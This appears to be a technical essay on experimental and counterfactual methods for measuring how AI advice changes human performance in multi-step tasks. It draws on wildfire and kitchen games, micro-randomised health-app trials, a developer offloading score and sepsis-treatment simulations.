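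### A wildfire game with fewer choices

The wildfire experiment in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* randomised whole games. Its 1,600 participants played ten games each, 16,000 in total. Each game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some on fire. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where there are more trees. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

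An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, scored the burning tiles each turn by how much putting each one out would help. Players could choose only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best. The researchers varied how close the scores had to be from one game to the next. At the strictest setting, players had little choice but to take the highest-scoring tile. At the loosest, they could choose any burning tile, which amounted to playing without the AI.

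At the best setting, the average reward was 29.65 per cent higher than when people played alone and 2.31 per cent higher than when the AI agent played alone. Each tile that catches fire lowers the reward, so these figures roughly measure how many fewer tiles burned.

This is evidence of complementarity in a task where each choice changes the next situation, but the lead over the AI is small and may be partly luck. The researchers tried about 40 settings and seem to have picked the best one using the same games they used to measure its lead. The highest of many noisy averages tends to be above its true value, so new games at that setting would give a more reliable figure.

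The experiment doesn't measure how far people would follow the AI by choice, because players could not put out tiles the AI had excluded. To measure that, researchers could highlight the same tiles for another group but let them click on any burning tile. If that group did worse, the restriction would account for part of the gain.

### Tips for running a kitchen

In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) tested advice that people were free to ignore. In their game, the player manages a virtual kitchen and tries to complete four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Workers chop the meat, cook it and plate the burger, in that order. They have different strengths, which the player discovers only by giving them jobs. Leaving a worker idle until a more suitable job comes up can save time.

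In the harder version, people played two rounds with a chef, a sous-chef and a server. The chef then left, and they played four more rounds with the other two workers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,011 people to see either no tip or one of three tips during those four rounds. One tip was selected by an algorithm that compared earlier players' decisions with the best possible ones, giving more weight to mistakes that hurt performance more. Experienced players chose another. The third came from a simpler algorithm that selected actions common under the best policy, whether or not they mattered much.

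| Tip after the chef left | Source | Players who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Server should cook twice | Algorithm | 24–48% |
| Server should cook once | Experienced players | 83–88% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | Simpler algorithm | Relatively few |

People who saw the algorithm's tip needed 37.1 steps on average in the last round, significantly fewer than any other group. Nineteen per cent of them matched the best possible result of 34 steps, compared with less than 1 per cent of each other group. The group without a tip took four rounds to do as well as the algorithm's group did in its first. The simpler algorithm's tip was part of the best policy, but it made people slower than no tip.

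In an easier version, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. Those who saw the algorithm's tip, "Chef should never plate", finished the last round in 22.5 steps on average. Of this group, 35 per cent finished in 20 steps, the fewest possible, compared with 24 to 29 per cent in the other groups.

The high figure for the experienced players' tip is weak evidence that the tip influenced people, because those given no tip had the server cook once about as often as those told to do so.

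The algorithm chose its tip using a version of the performance difference lemma with values that assume perfect play afterwards. It also assumed that a tip hardly changes which situations players reach. Both assumptions could have led to a poor choice, as they would in the walking game. But the comparison between groups doesn't depend on either, because it measures what people achieved when they were given the tip and otherwise played in their own way.

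### Why people didn't use the tip

Fewer than half of players followed the most effective tip, even in the last round. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from the 247 people who received the tip. Many found it counterintuitive because the server is slow at cooking. Others couldn't work out how to fit it into a plan, were unsure what it meant, or lost count of how often the server had cooked.

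Some players followed the tip and did worse. One had the server cook twice in the first round after the chef left and took 41 steps, then went back to once and took 38 in each remaining round. Another ignored the tip for two rounds, taking 38 steps each time, then followed it in the last two and took 34 each time. Having the server cook twice is necessary for the best result, but it helps only if the rest of the plan fits. A player can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking once, so a tip to do that might have been safer for many people.

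In a follow-up, Lee and Sinchaisri asked 60 new players before each of the four rounds whether they intended to follow the tip. In the first two rounds, the players' intentions did not correlate significantly with what they did. In the last two, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.32. Some people who did not follow the tip may have wanted to but not known how, so a low rate of following advice in a multi-step task isn't necessarily a sign of distrust.

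This complicates a common way of estimating how much advice helps those who use it, which is to divide its effect on the average score by the share of people whose behaviour it changed. If advice raises the average score by 2 points and leads 40 per cent of people to take a recommended action they otherwise wouldn't have taken, the estimated effect on those people is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points. Comparing users with non-users would undo the randomisation, because better players may find a tip easier to apply.

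The calculation assumes that the advice affects only the people who follow it. But in the follow-up, 57 per cent of those who thought the tip was probably flawed but planned to try it said it had given them new ideas, as did 47 per cent of those who planned to ignore it. People can reject a tip and still play differently because of it. Comparing whole runs captures this influence, but measuring the share who followed the tip does not.

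### Switching advice on and off within a run

Researchers can find out when advice helps by switching it on or off at random at each step. Health researchers do this in micro-randomised trials, which Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) present in *Micro-Randomized Trials* as a way to improve phone apps that send people prompts.

Their example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day, the app randomises whether to send an activity suggestion, with a 40 per cent chance of sending one. Over six weeks, each person is randomised 210 times. A wristband counts the person's steps in the following hour. The researchers can then compare step counts after a suggestion with those after no suggestion, both between people and within the same person.

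The app never sends suggestions while someone is driving or already walking, so the results apply only to moments when it can send one. These moments may change if the app makes people more active. Similarly, a player who never reaches the river provides no information about advice to use the bridge.

Researchers can also randomise the form of a message. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a planned trial in which an app randomly chooses one of three kinds of reminder at each mealtime and records whether the person logs a meal within two hours. The researchers will also check whether the reminders become less effective over time. An experiment with AI advice could randomise explanations in the same way.

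Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, give a formal definition of the effect at one step. A person's history is everything recorded before the switch, including earlier situations, choices, results and advice. In the terms used for AI advice, the definition is:

effect of advice at a step = average result if advice appears at that step − average result if it doesn't, for people with the same history

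The difference is called a proximal effect when the result is measured soon afterwards, and a lagged effect when it is measured several steps later. Researchers can also average over parts of the history, for example to get one effect for everyone who reaches the river.

Randomisation identifies this effect because the random draw takes place after the history is complete. So among people with the same history, those who get advice and those who don't are alike on average, even in things nobody recorded, such as tiredness or a private plan. People who accept advice may differ in these ways from people who reject it, because accepting isn't assigned at random.

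Every person must have some chance of getting advice and some chance of not getting it. If that chance depends on the history, researchers also have to correct for it. Suppose advice adds 2 points for everyone. A hundred struggling players score 2 without it and get it 80 per cent of the time, while a hundred strong players score 8 without it and get it 20 per cent of the time. The average is 5.2 with advice and 6.8 without, so advice appears harmful. Researchers can correct this by weighting each result by one divided by the player's chance of being assigned the condition they got, whether advice or no advice. A struggling player who got advice then counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times, and a strong player who got it counts 5 times. The weighted averages are 7 with advice and 5 without, which gives the correct effect of +2.

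### The walking game with random advice

Suppose 1,000 players each play the walking game once, with an even chance of getting advice at each of the two steps. As before, with advice, 80 per cent go right at the fork, 20 per cent use the bridge at the river and 50 per cent walk around the hill. At a step without advice, players choose as they would alone.

| Where advice may appear | Players with advice | Players without | Average final score with advice | Average final score without | Effect |
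|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 500 | 500 | 3.49 | 6.25 | −2.76 |
| River | 200 | 200 | 3.6 | 2 | +1.6 |
| Hill | 300 | 300 | 6.5 | 6 | +0.5 |

The table shows that advice does harm at the fork but helps at the river and the hill, which the comparison of whole runs could not reveal. The researcher could stop giving advice at the fork, or look for ways to persuade more people to use the bridge.

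### Why the effects of single steps don't add up

The three effects in the table add up to −0.66, but the total effect of giving advice at every step is −1.82. One reason for the difference is that nobody visits both the river and the hill. In this experiment, 40 per cent of players reach the river and 60 per cent reach the hill, so the average effect of advice at the second step is 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. Adding this to −2.76 gives the correct total of −1.82.

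This weighted sum is correct only because the game has two steps and a 50 per cent chance of advice at each. If advice appeared 40 per cent of the time, as in HeartSteps, the same calculation would give about −2.00. With more steps, it can fail even at 50 per cent. Suppose advice adds 8 points in a three-step task, but only if the person gets it at all three steps. At any one step, the other two pieces of advice both appear in a quarter of runs, so the measured effect of advice at that step is 2 points. The sum is therefore 6 points instead of 8.

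The sum can be wrong because the effect of advice at one step depends on the advice people get at other steps. At the fork, advice lowers the score by 3.2 points if no later step has advice and by 2.32 points if every later step does. Boruvka and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report, with each estimated effect, how often people received treatment. An effect measured when advice appears half the time may not apply when it appears every time.

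Proximal effects are even less suitable for adding up because they leave out later consequences. A suggestion might add 300 steps in the next hour but lead the person to skip an evening walk of the same length. The benefit can also come later, as in Klasnja and colleagues' example of someone who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar but remembers it the next day and goes.

AI advice may change how often people follow later advice. In Steyvers and Mayer's simulation, people always make the right choice in familiar situations, so advice there has no immediate effect. But each unnecessary recommendation cuts their chance of following the next one by 30 per cent. After three of them, someone who started by following all advice will follow only 34 per cent of it. In an unfamiliar situation, where people are right 30 per cent of the time without advice, this lowers their chance of being right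 with advice from 100 to 54 per cent. A trial that measured only immediate results would find no effect from any of the three unnecessary recommendations.

*MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs for digital health, therefore recommends micro-randomised trials for studying short-term effects, and trials that randomise participants fewer times for studying the longer-term effects of weeks or months of treatment.

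The multi-step experiments with AI described so far, including the wildfire, kitchen, naval battle and chess experiments, did not randomly switch advice on and off from one step to the next. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial with AI recommendations. The wildfire experiment came close because its system added a small random amount to the AI's scores at every turn, so chance sometimes determined whether a tile was available. But the researchers used this variation to find the best setting for the whole game, not to estimate what happened when a tile became available.

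### A combined design

Researchers could measure both the total effect of advice and its effects at single steps by randomising it across whole tasks and within them. The closest precedent among health apps is *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a plan to test an app for chronic pain. The researchers will compare versions of the app with and without its timed prompts for four weeks, then run a 12-week micro-randomised trial. They will use the first trial mainly to design the second, whereas an experiment on AI advice could randomise at both levels at once.

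The experiment would have three groups, and each person would stay in the same group throughout. One group would never get advice, one would get it at every step, and one would get it at a random half of the steps. The group with constant advice is necessary because comparing the other two would show only the effect of having advice half the time.

The researchers would also ask for initial answers in a random half of each person's runs, and would tell people at the start of each run whether it will include these questions. In those runs, they would ask at one step in five, chosen at random. In the group with random advice, they would make the draw for advice after the person gives an initial answer, so the answer can't depend on the draw.

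| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Constant advice against no advice, in runs without questions | Total effect of advice |
| Steps with and without advice, in the group with random advice | Effect of advice at a step, when it appears half the time |
| Runs with and without questions | Total effect of asking for initial answers, including any change in how people plan |
| Steps with and without a question, in runs with questions | Immediate effect of being asked |
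| Initial and final answers at steps without advice | How often people change their minds unprompted by advice |

Researchers can also check whether initial answers follow the unassisted policy. At the first step, before the groups reach different situations, they can compare the initial answers of people who expect advice with the answers of people who know they won't get any.

The cost depends mainly on how many people are needed to measure the total effect. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each person plays once, the researchers need about 393 people per group, or 1,179 for all three groups. If each person plays ten times and the correlation between a person's results is 0.3, they need about 146 per group. If they set aside half the runs for questions, five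 remain for measuring the total effect, and they need 173 people per group, or 519 altogether. The wildfire experiment cost £5,280, or £3.30 per person, but an experiment with doctors would cost far more.

Experiments can detect effects at single steps with few people if the result comes quickly. Klasnja and colleagues calculate that HeartSteps needs 43 people to detect a small effect of 0.1 standard deviations on the number of steps walked in the next hour if people are available for a suggestion half the time, and 33 if they are available 70 per cent of the time. Each person provides up to 210 comparisons.

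The effect of advice at a single step on the final result is much harder to detect than the effect of advice across the whole task. If a total effect of 0.2 standard deviations comes equally from ten steps, each contributes about 0.02. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs. Researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by grouping similar steps, such as all decisions made under time pressure, but then they learn only the average effect for each group.

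Testing whether asking for an initial answer changes how people respond to advice also takes many steps, because it means comparing the effect of advice with and without the question. If people are asked at half the steps, detecting a difference between the two effects takes four times as many steps as detecting an effect of advice of the same size. If they are asked at one step in five, it takes about six times as many, but the questions interrupt them less often.

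Few experiments need every part of the design. A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI system can compare doctors who have it at every step with doctors who never have it, without collecting initial answers. A developer who wants to reduce unnecessary alerts needs the group with random advice, and then needs to compare whole runs of the old and new versions.

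## Reconstructing what the person would have done without advice

Randomised experiments show how advice changes results on average, but not how a particular run would have gone without it. Researchers may want to know this if, say, a patient died after a doctor followed an AI's recommendation. Sometimes they have only recordings of people working with AI and no comparison group. In either case, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the advice. They can replay the task in a simulator, learn from past data how people act alone, or rewrite the record as if there had been no AI.

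### Replaying the task from a saved state

Suppose a player in a version of the wildfire game intends to put out tile 34, sees the AI recommend tile 61, and switches. Because the game runs on a computer, a researcher can copy the board at that moment. The researcher then puts out tile 34 in one copy and tile 61 in the other, runs both games to the end, and compares the number of healthy tiles.

The simulator works out how the fire spreads, but someone still has to choose a tile on every later turn. If a strong program chooses, it plays both copies better than the player would have, which gives the wrong effect, as it did in the walking game. The original player can't finish both copies either, because they would use what they learnt in the first when playing the second. The researcher therefore needs other people of similar skill, randomly assigned to one copy or the other, or a model of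 how such people play. A new player doesn't share the original player's plan or opinion of the AI, so the researcher has to assume that these differences have little effect on the result.

If the AI gives no further advice in either copy, the difference between the copies estimates the value of the final action minus the value of the initial one. Researchers can add up these differences over all the revisions in a run to get the total effect of advice. If the AI keeps advising in both copies, the difference estimates what the revision was worth to someone who would keep getting advice, and these differences don't add up to the total effect.

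Chance can hide the effect of a switch, because the fire may happen to spread faster in one copy. Researchers can reduce this noise by using the same random events in both:

variance of the difference = variance in copy 1 + variance in copy 2 − 2 × covariance

Suppose the number of healthy tiles has a standard deviation of 10 in each copy of the game. If the random events in the two copies are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 14, and it takes 800 pairs of games to estimate the average difference with a standard error of half a tile. If shared events produce a correlation of 0.9 between the copies, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 4.5 without changing the expected difference, and 80 pairs are enough.

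Each random number has to be assigned to a particular event, such as whether fire would jump from tile 34 to tile 35 on turn six. If the program takes the next number from a list instead, one extra burning tile in one copy shifts all the numbers after it, and the same event no longer gets the same number in both copies. The benefit of sharing random numbers also shrinks as the two boards become less alike.

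### Learning how people act alone

The chess network that Narayanan and colleagues trained is one model of unassisted behaviour. A researcher can use such a model to simulate an unassisted run from the start, or to continue from a state that someone reached with advice. Continuing from an advised state is much riskier, because unassisted people may rarely reach that state.

Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 past players in the walking game went right without advice, and that two of those 10 used the bridge. The model's estimate of the river's value would be 3.6 points. If three had used the bridge, it would be 4.4. An error of this size hardly matters when simulating ordinary unassisted play, because only 1 per cent of players get to the river, so the estimated average changes by just 0.008 points. But the estimated effect of going right changes by 0.8 points for every player the AI sends there.

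Collecting more data of the same kind would reduce the random error, but not any bias from players who went right on their own because they knew the bridge was safe. In long tasks, a small prediction error can also take the simulated player into a slightly unusual state, for which the model had fewer training examples and is more likely to make another error.

Initial answers can help fill this gap. If the AI's advice has led a player to the river and the player's initial answer is to wade, the researcher learns what someone like them would do there without further advice. Adding such answers to the training data gives the model examples from the states where they are most useful, provided people answer as they would if they expected no more help. Researchers can also switch advice off at random steps and check whether the model predicts what people do next.

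A model may still fail because the record leaves out something the person saw. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* allows for this in its causal model, where the person sees the full situation and the AI system may see only part of it. For example, a doctor may learn something from talking to a patient that isn't recorded in the patient's file. A model trained on the files would make the same prediction for two patients with identical files, even if the doctor would treat them differently.

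### Rewriting a workflow without the AI

Researchers studying everyday work with AI often have neither a simulator nor a large collection of earlier unassisted runs. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to rewrite recordings of people at work. The goal is to measure how much of their mental effort people hand over to AI when programming.

Forty freelance developers each built one of four small web applications: a timer that suggests breaks, a recipe finder, a board for arranging pictures, or a project planner. They could use any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the rest had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure of reliance should give the one-hour group higher scores.

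Software recorded the developers' clicks, key presses and screens. Language models turned each recording into a list of steps, such as editing a style sheet or asking the AI for a new layout, and identified those that involved AI. GPT-5.2 then replaced each of these with the steps a person without AI might have taken. Its instructions were to make the same code changes, in steps about as large as those around them, and it could bring in other tools. The replacement steps describe what an average user would do, not what the particular developer would have done.

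In one example, a developer accepted several AI-suggested changes to make a page work on phones. GPT-5.2 replaced this single step with nine, including finding the style files, editing them, checking the page at several screen sizes and running tests.

The score is the share of steps that the AI saved:

offloading score = (steps in rewritten workflow − steps in recorded workflow) ÷ steps in rewritten workflow

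If a recorded workflow has 100 steps, 10 of them with AI, and the language model replaces each of those 10 with six steps, the rewritten workflow has 150 steps. The score is the 50 additional steps divided by 150, or 0.33.

| Average | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
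| Self-reported mental effort | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score detects differences in reliance that simpler measures miss. They compare it with the last two measures in the table, among others, but not with the share of steps that involved AI. That share also separates the groups, and it requires no rewriting. If GPT-5.2 had replaced every AI step with exactly six others, the average shares would give scores of about 0.45 and 0.33, close to the reported ones. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the rewriting added little to a simple count of AI steps.

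Twenty developers each rated five rewritten steps from their own workflows. They agreed that more than 60 per cent were reasonable ways to achieve the same sub-goal, and disagreed for 15 per cent. On four other short programming tasks, the rewritten workflows resembled people's recorded workflows for the same task more closely than those for other tasks. This shows that the language model wrote about the right task, but the similarity score depends on how many steps it wrote.

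Scores were stable when the researchers used a smaller language model or reworded some of the steps. Scores fell by 6.9, 9.0 and 12.9 per cent when the researchers replaced 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the AI steps with their unassisted versions. But the formula almost guarantees a fall, because replacing steps this way lengthens the recorded workflow and barely changes the rewritten one.

The developers also answered ten questions about how their application worked. Those with higher offloading scores did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.15). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a cluster of 11 people who had relied on AI fairly heavily and still understood their code, but almost any trend gets stronger when the people who fit it worst are left out.

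### Would they have written the same code?

The researchers told the language model to make the same code changes, so they assumed that an unassisted developer would reach the same program by a longer route. This assumption removes the divergence that makes multi-step tasks hard to study. In the walking game, it would be like assuming that the player would have crossed the bridge anyway and asking how much longer they would have taken to get there.

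The developers' own reports cast doubt on this assumption. Five of the 11 people in the cluster said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. In interviews, developers who had high scores but understood their code poorly said they had sometimes been unaware that their application contained certain features, which they are unlikely to have written by hand.

Many would also have run out of time. At the one-hour group's average score, the rewritten workflow has about 1.8 times as many steps as the recorded one. A developer who used the full hour would need nearly two hours to finish the rewritten workflow at the same pace. Without AI, they would therefore probably have left something out or chosen a simpler design.

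A simpler design would then have changed the later steps. A developer who couldn't get pictures to resize might have settled for a fixed size, and then wouldn't have needed to work out how to save each picture's dimensions. In the rewritten workflow, the developer solves that problem by hand. The workflow may even rely on the AI's plans. In the phone example, the first of the nine replacement steps is to open notes summarising the fixes, and those notes may well have come from the AI.

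The score makes more sense as an estimate of the work needed to reproduce the result without AI. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten workflows may be unrealistic and that an average user may poorly represent developers of very different skill. To estimate what someone would have produced alone, researchers could have a language model continue from the last step before the developer turned to AI, without showing it the AI's code, and stop it when the time ran out. They would need to check its predictions against the work of developers who did the same tasks without AI, a group this study lacked.

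### What would have happened to one patient

Even with a perfect simulator and a perfect model of the person, researchers may not know what would have happened in a particular case, because chance also played a part. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, address this problem in sepsis treatment. They use a structural causal model, here a set of rules that determine a patient's next state from the current state, the treatment and a random component. They infer which random values could have produced what actually happened. They then keep those values, change the treatments and compute the trajectory that would have followed, called a counterfactual trajectory.

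The result depends on how the random component works. The table applies an example from their paper to a patient's condition the next day.

| Condition the next day | Chance with treatment given | Chance with alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 25% | 0% |
| Unchanged | 25% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 30% | 25% |
| Recovered | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the patient was unchanged after the treatment they received. One possible rule draws a number from 0 to 100 and assigns each condition a range, in the order of the table. The patient's number was therefore between 25 and 50. With the alternative treatment, that range belongs to "slightly better", so the patient would have improved slightly. A second rule puts "recovered" before "slightly better", so the same number means the patient would have recovered. Both rules produce exactly the percentages in the table, so even a randomised trial of the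 two treatments couldn't show which is right.

Oberst and Sontag consider the first result unintuitive, because the alternative makes "slightly better" less likely while "unchanged" stays as likely as before. They use a third rule, under which the outcome can change only to one that has become more likely relative to the outcome that occurred. By this rule, the patient would have had a 77 per cent chance of staying unchanged and a 23 per cent chance of recovering. Oberst and Sontag say that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data".

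All three rules predict that, over many patients, half would recover with the alternative. Researchers therefore don't need to choose a rule to estimate the average effect of advice, but they do if they want to claim that advice harmed a particular patient.

Missing information can make the averages wrong as well. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy, then trained a program on the records with blood glucose and diabetes left out. The program's policy looked better than the original in standard evaluations and in the counterfactual trajectories, but it was worse when run in the full simulator. About a tenth of the 1,000 patients had died but would supposedly have survived under the new policy. The researchers examined one of these cases and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

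*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses the same kind of causal model to find a better series of actions that differs from the real one in no more than a chosen number of places. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each state and each number of changes still available. The player who went right and waded could have scored 10 points with one change, by using the bridge. Knowing this could help the player learn from the mistake, but it isn't what they would have done without advice, which was to go left and climb the hill for 6 points. To reconstruct that path, a researcher would have to replace the best actions with predictions of what the player would have done at each step.

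### Effects that pass through another person's choices

*Agent-Specific Effects* isolates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through the clinician's later decisions. Suppose the AI chose drug C, the clinician made only routine checks, and the patient died. If the AI had chosen drug E, the clinician would have monitored the patient closely and the patient would have lived. The method compares three versions of events:

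1. In the first, the AI chooses drug E and everyone responds as they naturally would. The researcher notes that the clinician monitors the patient closely.
2. The second is what actually happened with drug C. The researcher notes the AI's later actions.
3. The third keeps drug C and the AI's later actions from the second version, but uses the clinician's actions from the first.

If the patient survives in the third version, close monitoring would have been enough to save them without a change of drug. A simpler method with only two versions can attribute part of the effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI.

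The researchers tried this in a simulation in which an AI recommended one of eight treatments each round and a clinician, also a computer program, could override it. For each level of the clinician's trust in the AI, they took 100 runs in which the patient died. They looked for changes to a single action by the AI or the clinician that would have had at least an 80 per cent chance of preventing the death, and found 9,197.

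At a trust level of 0.6, the clinician's later choices accounted for much of the benefit. For close to 40 per cent of the alternative AI actions, those choices alone would have had more than a 75 per cent chance of preventing the death. An investigator looking only at the total effect might have concluded that the AI had picked the wrong treatment, when a different response from the clinician would probably have prevented the death. The effect due to the clinician's choices shrank as trust rose, and fell to zero when the clinician always followed the AI.

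Data alone can't determine how much of an effect passes through the clinician, even on average and even if researchers can randomise the actions. *Agent-Specific Effects* therefore assumes that the possible outcomes have a known order and that a higher random draw never leads to a lower outcome. Under this rule, with the conditions ordered as in the table, the patient would have been slightly better. Oberst and Sontag's rule excludes that answer.

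The researchers tested how much the order matters in another simulation, where they knew the true order, and found that some wrong orders caused large errors. In the sepsis simulation, where they didn't know the true order, five other randomly chosen orders gave similar results. This is somewhat reassuring about the general pattern, but it doesn't show that the figures for a particular patient are right.

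To apply the method to real clinicians, researchers would also need to predict how each clinician would respond to a recommendation they never received. The clinicians' initial and final answers could help train a model of those responses, but only for the kinds of recommendations and states the clinicians had seen.
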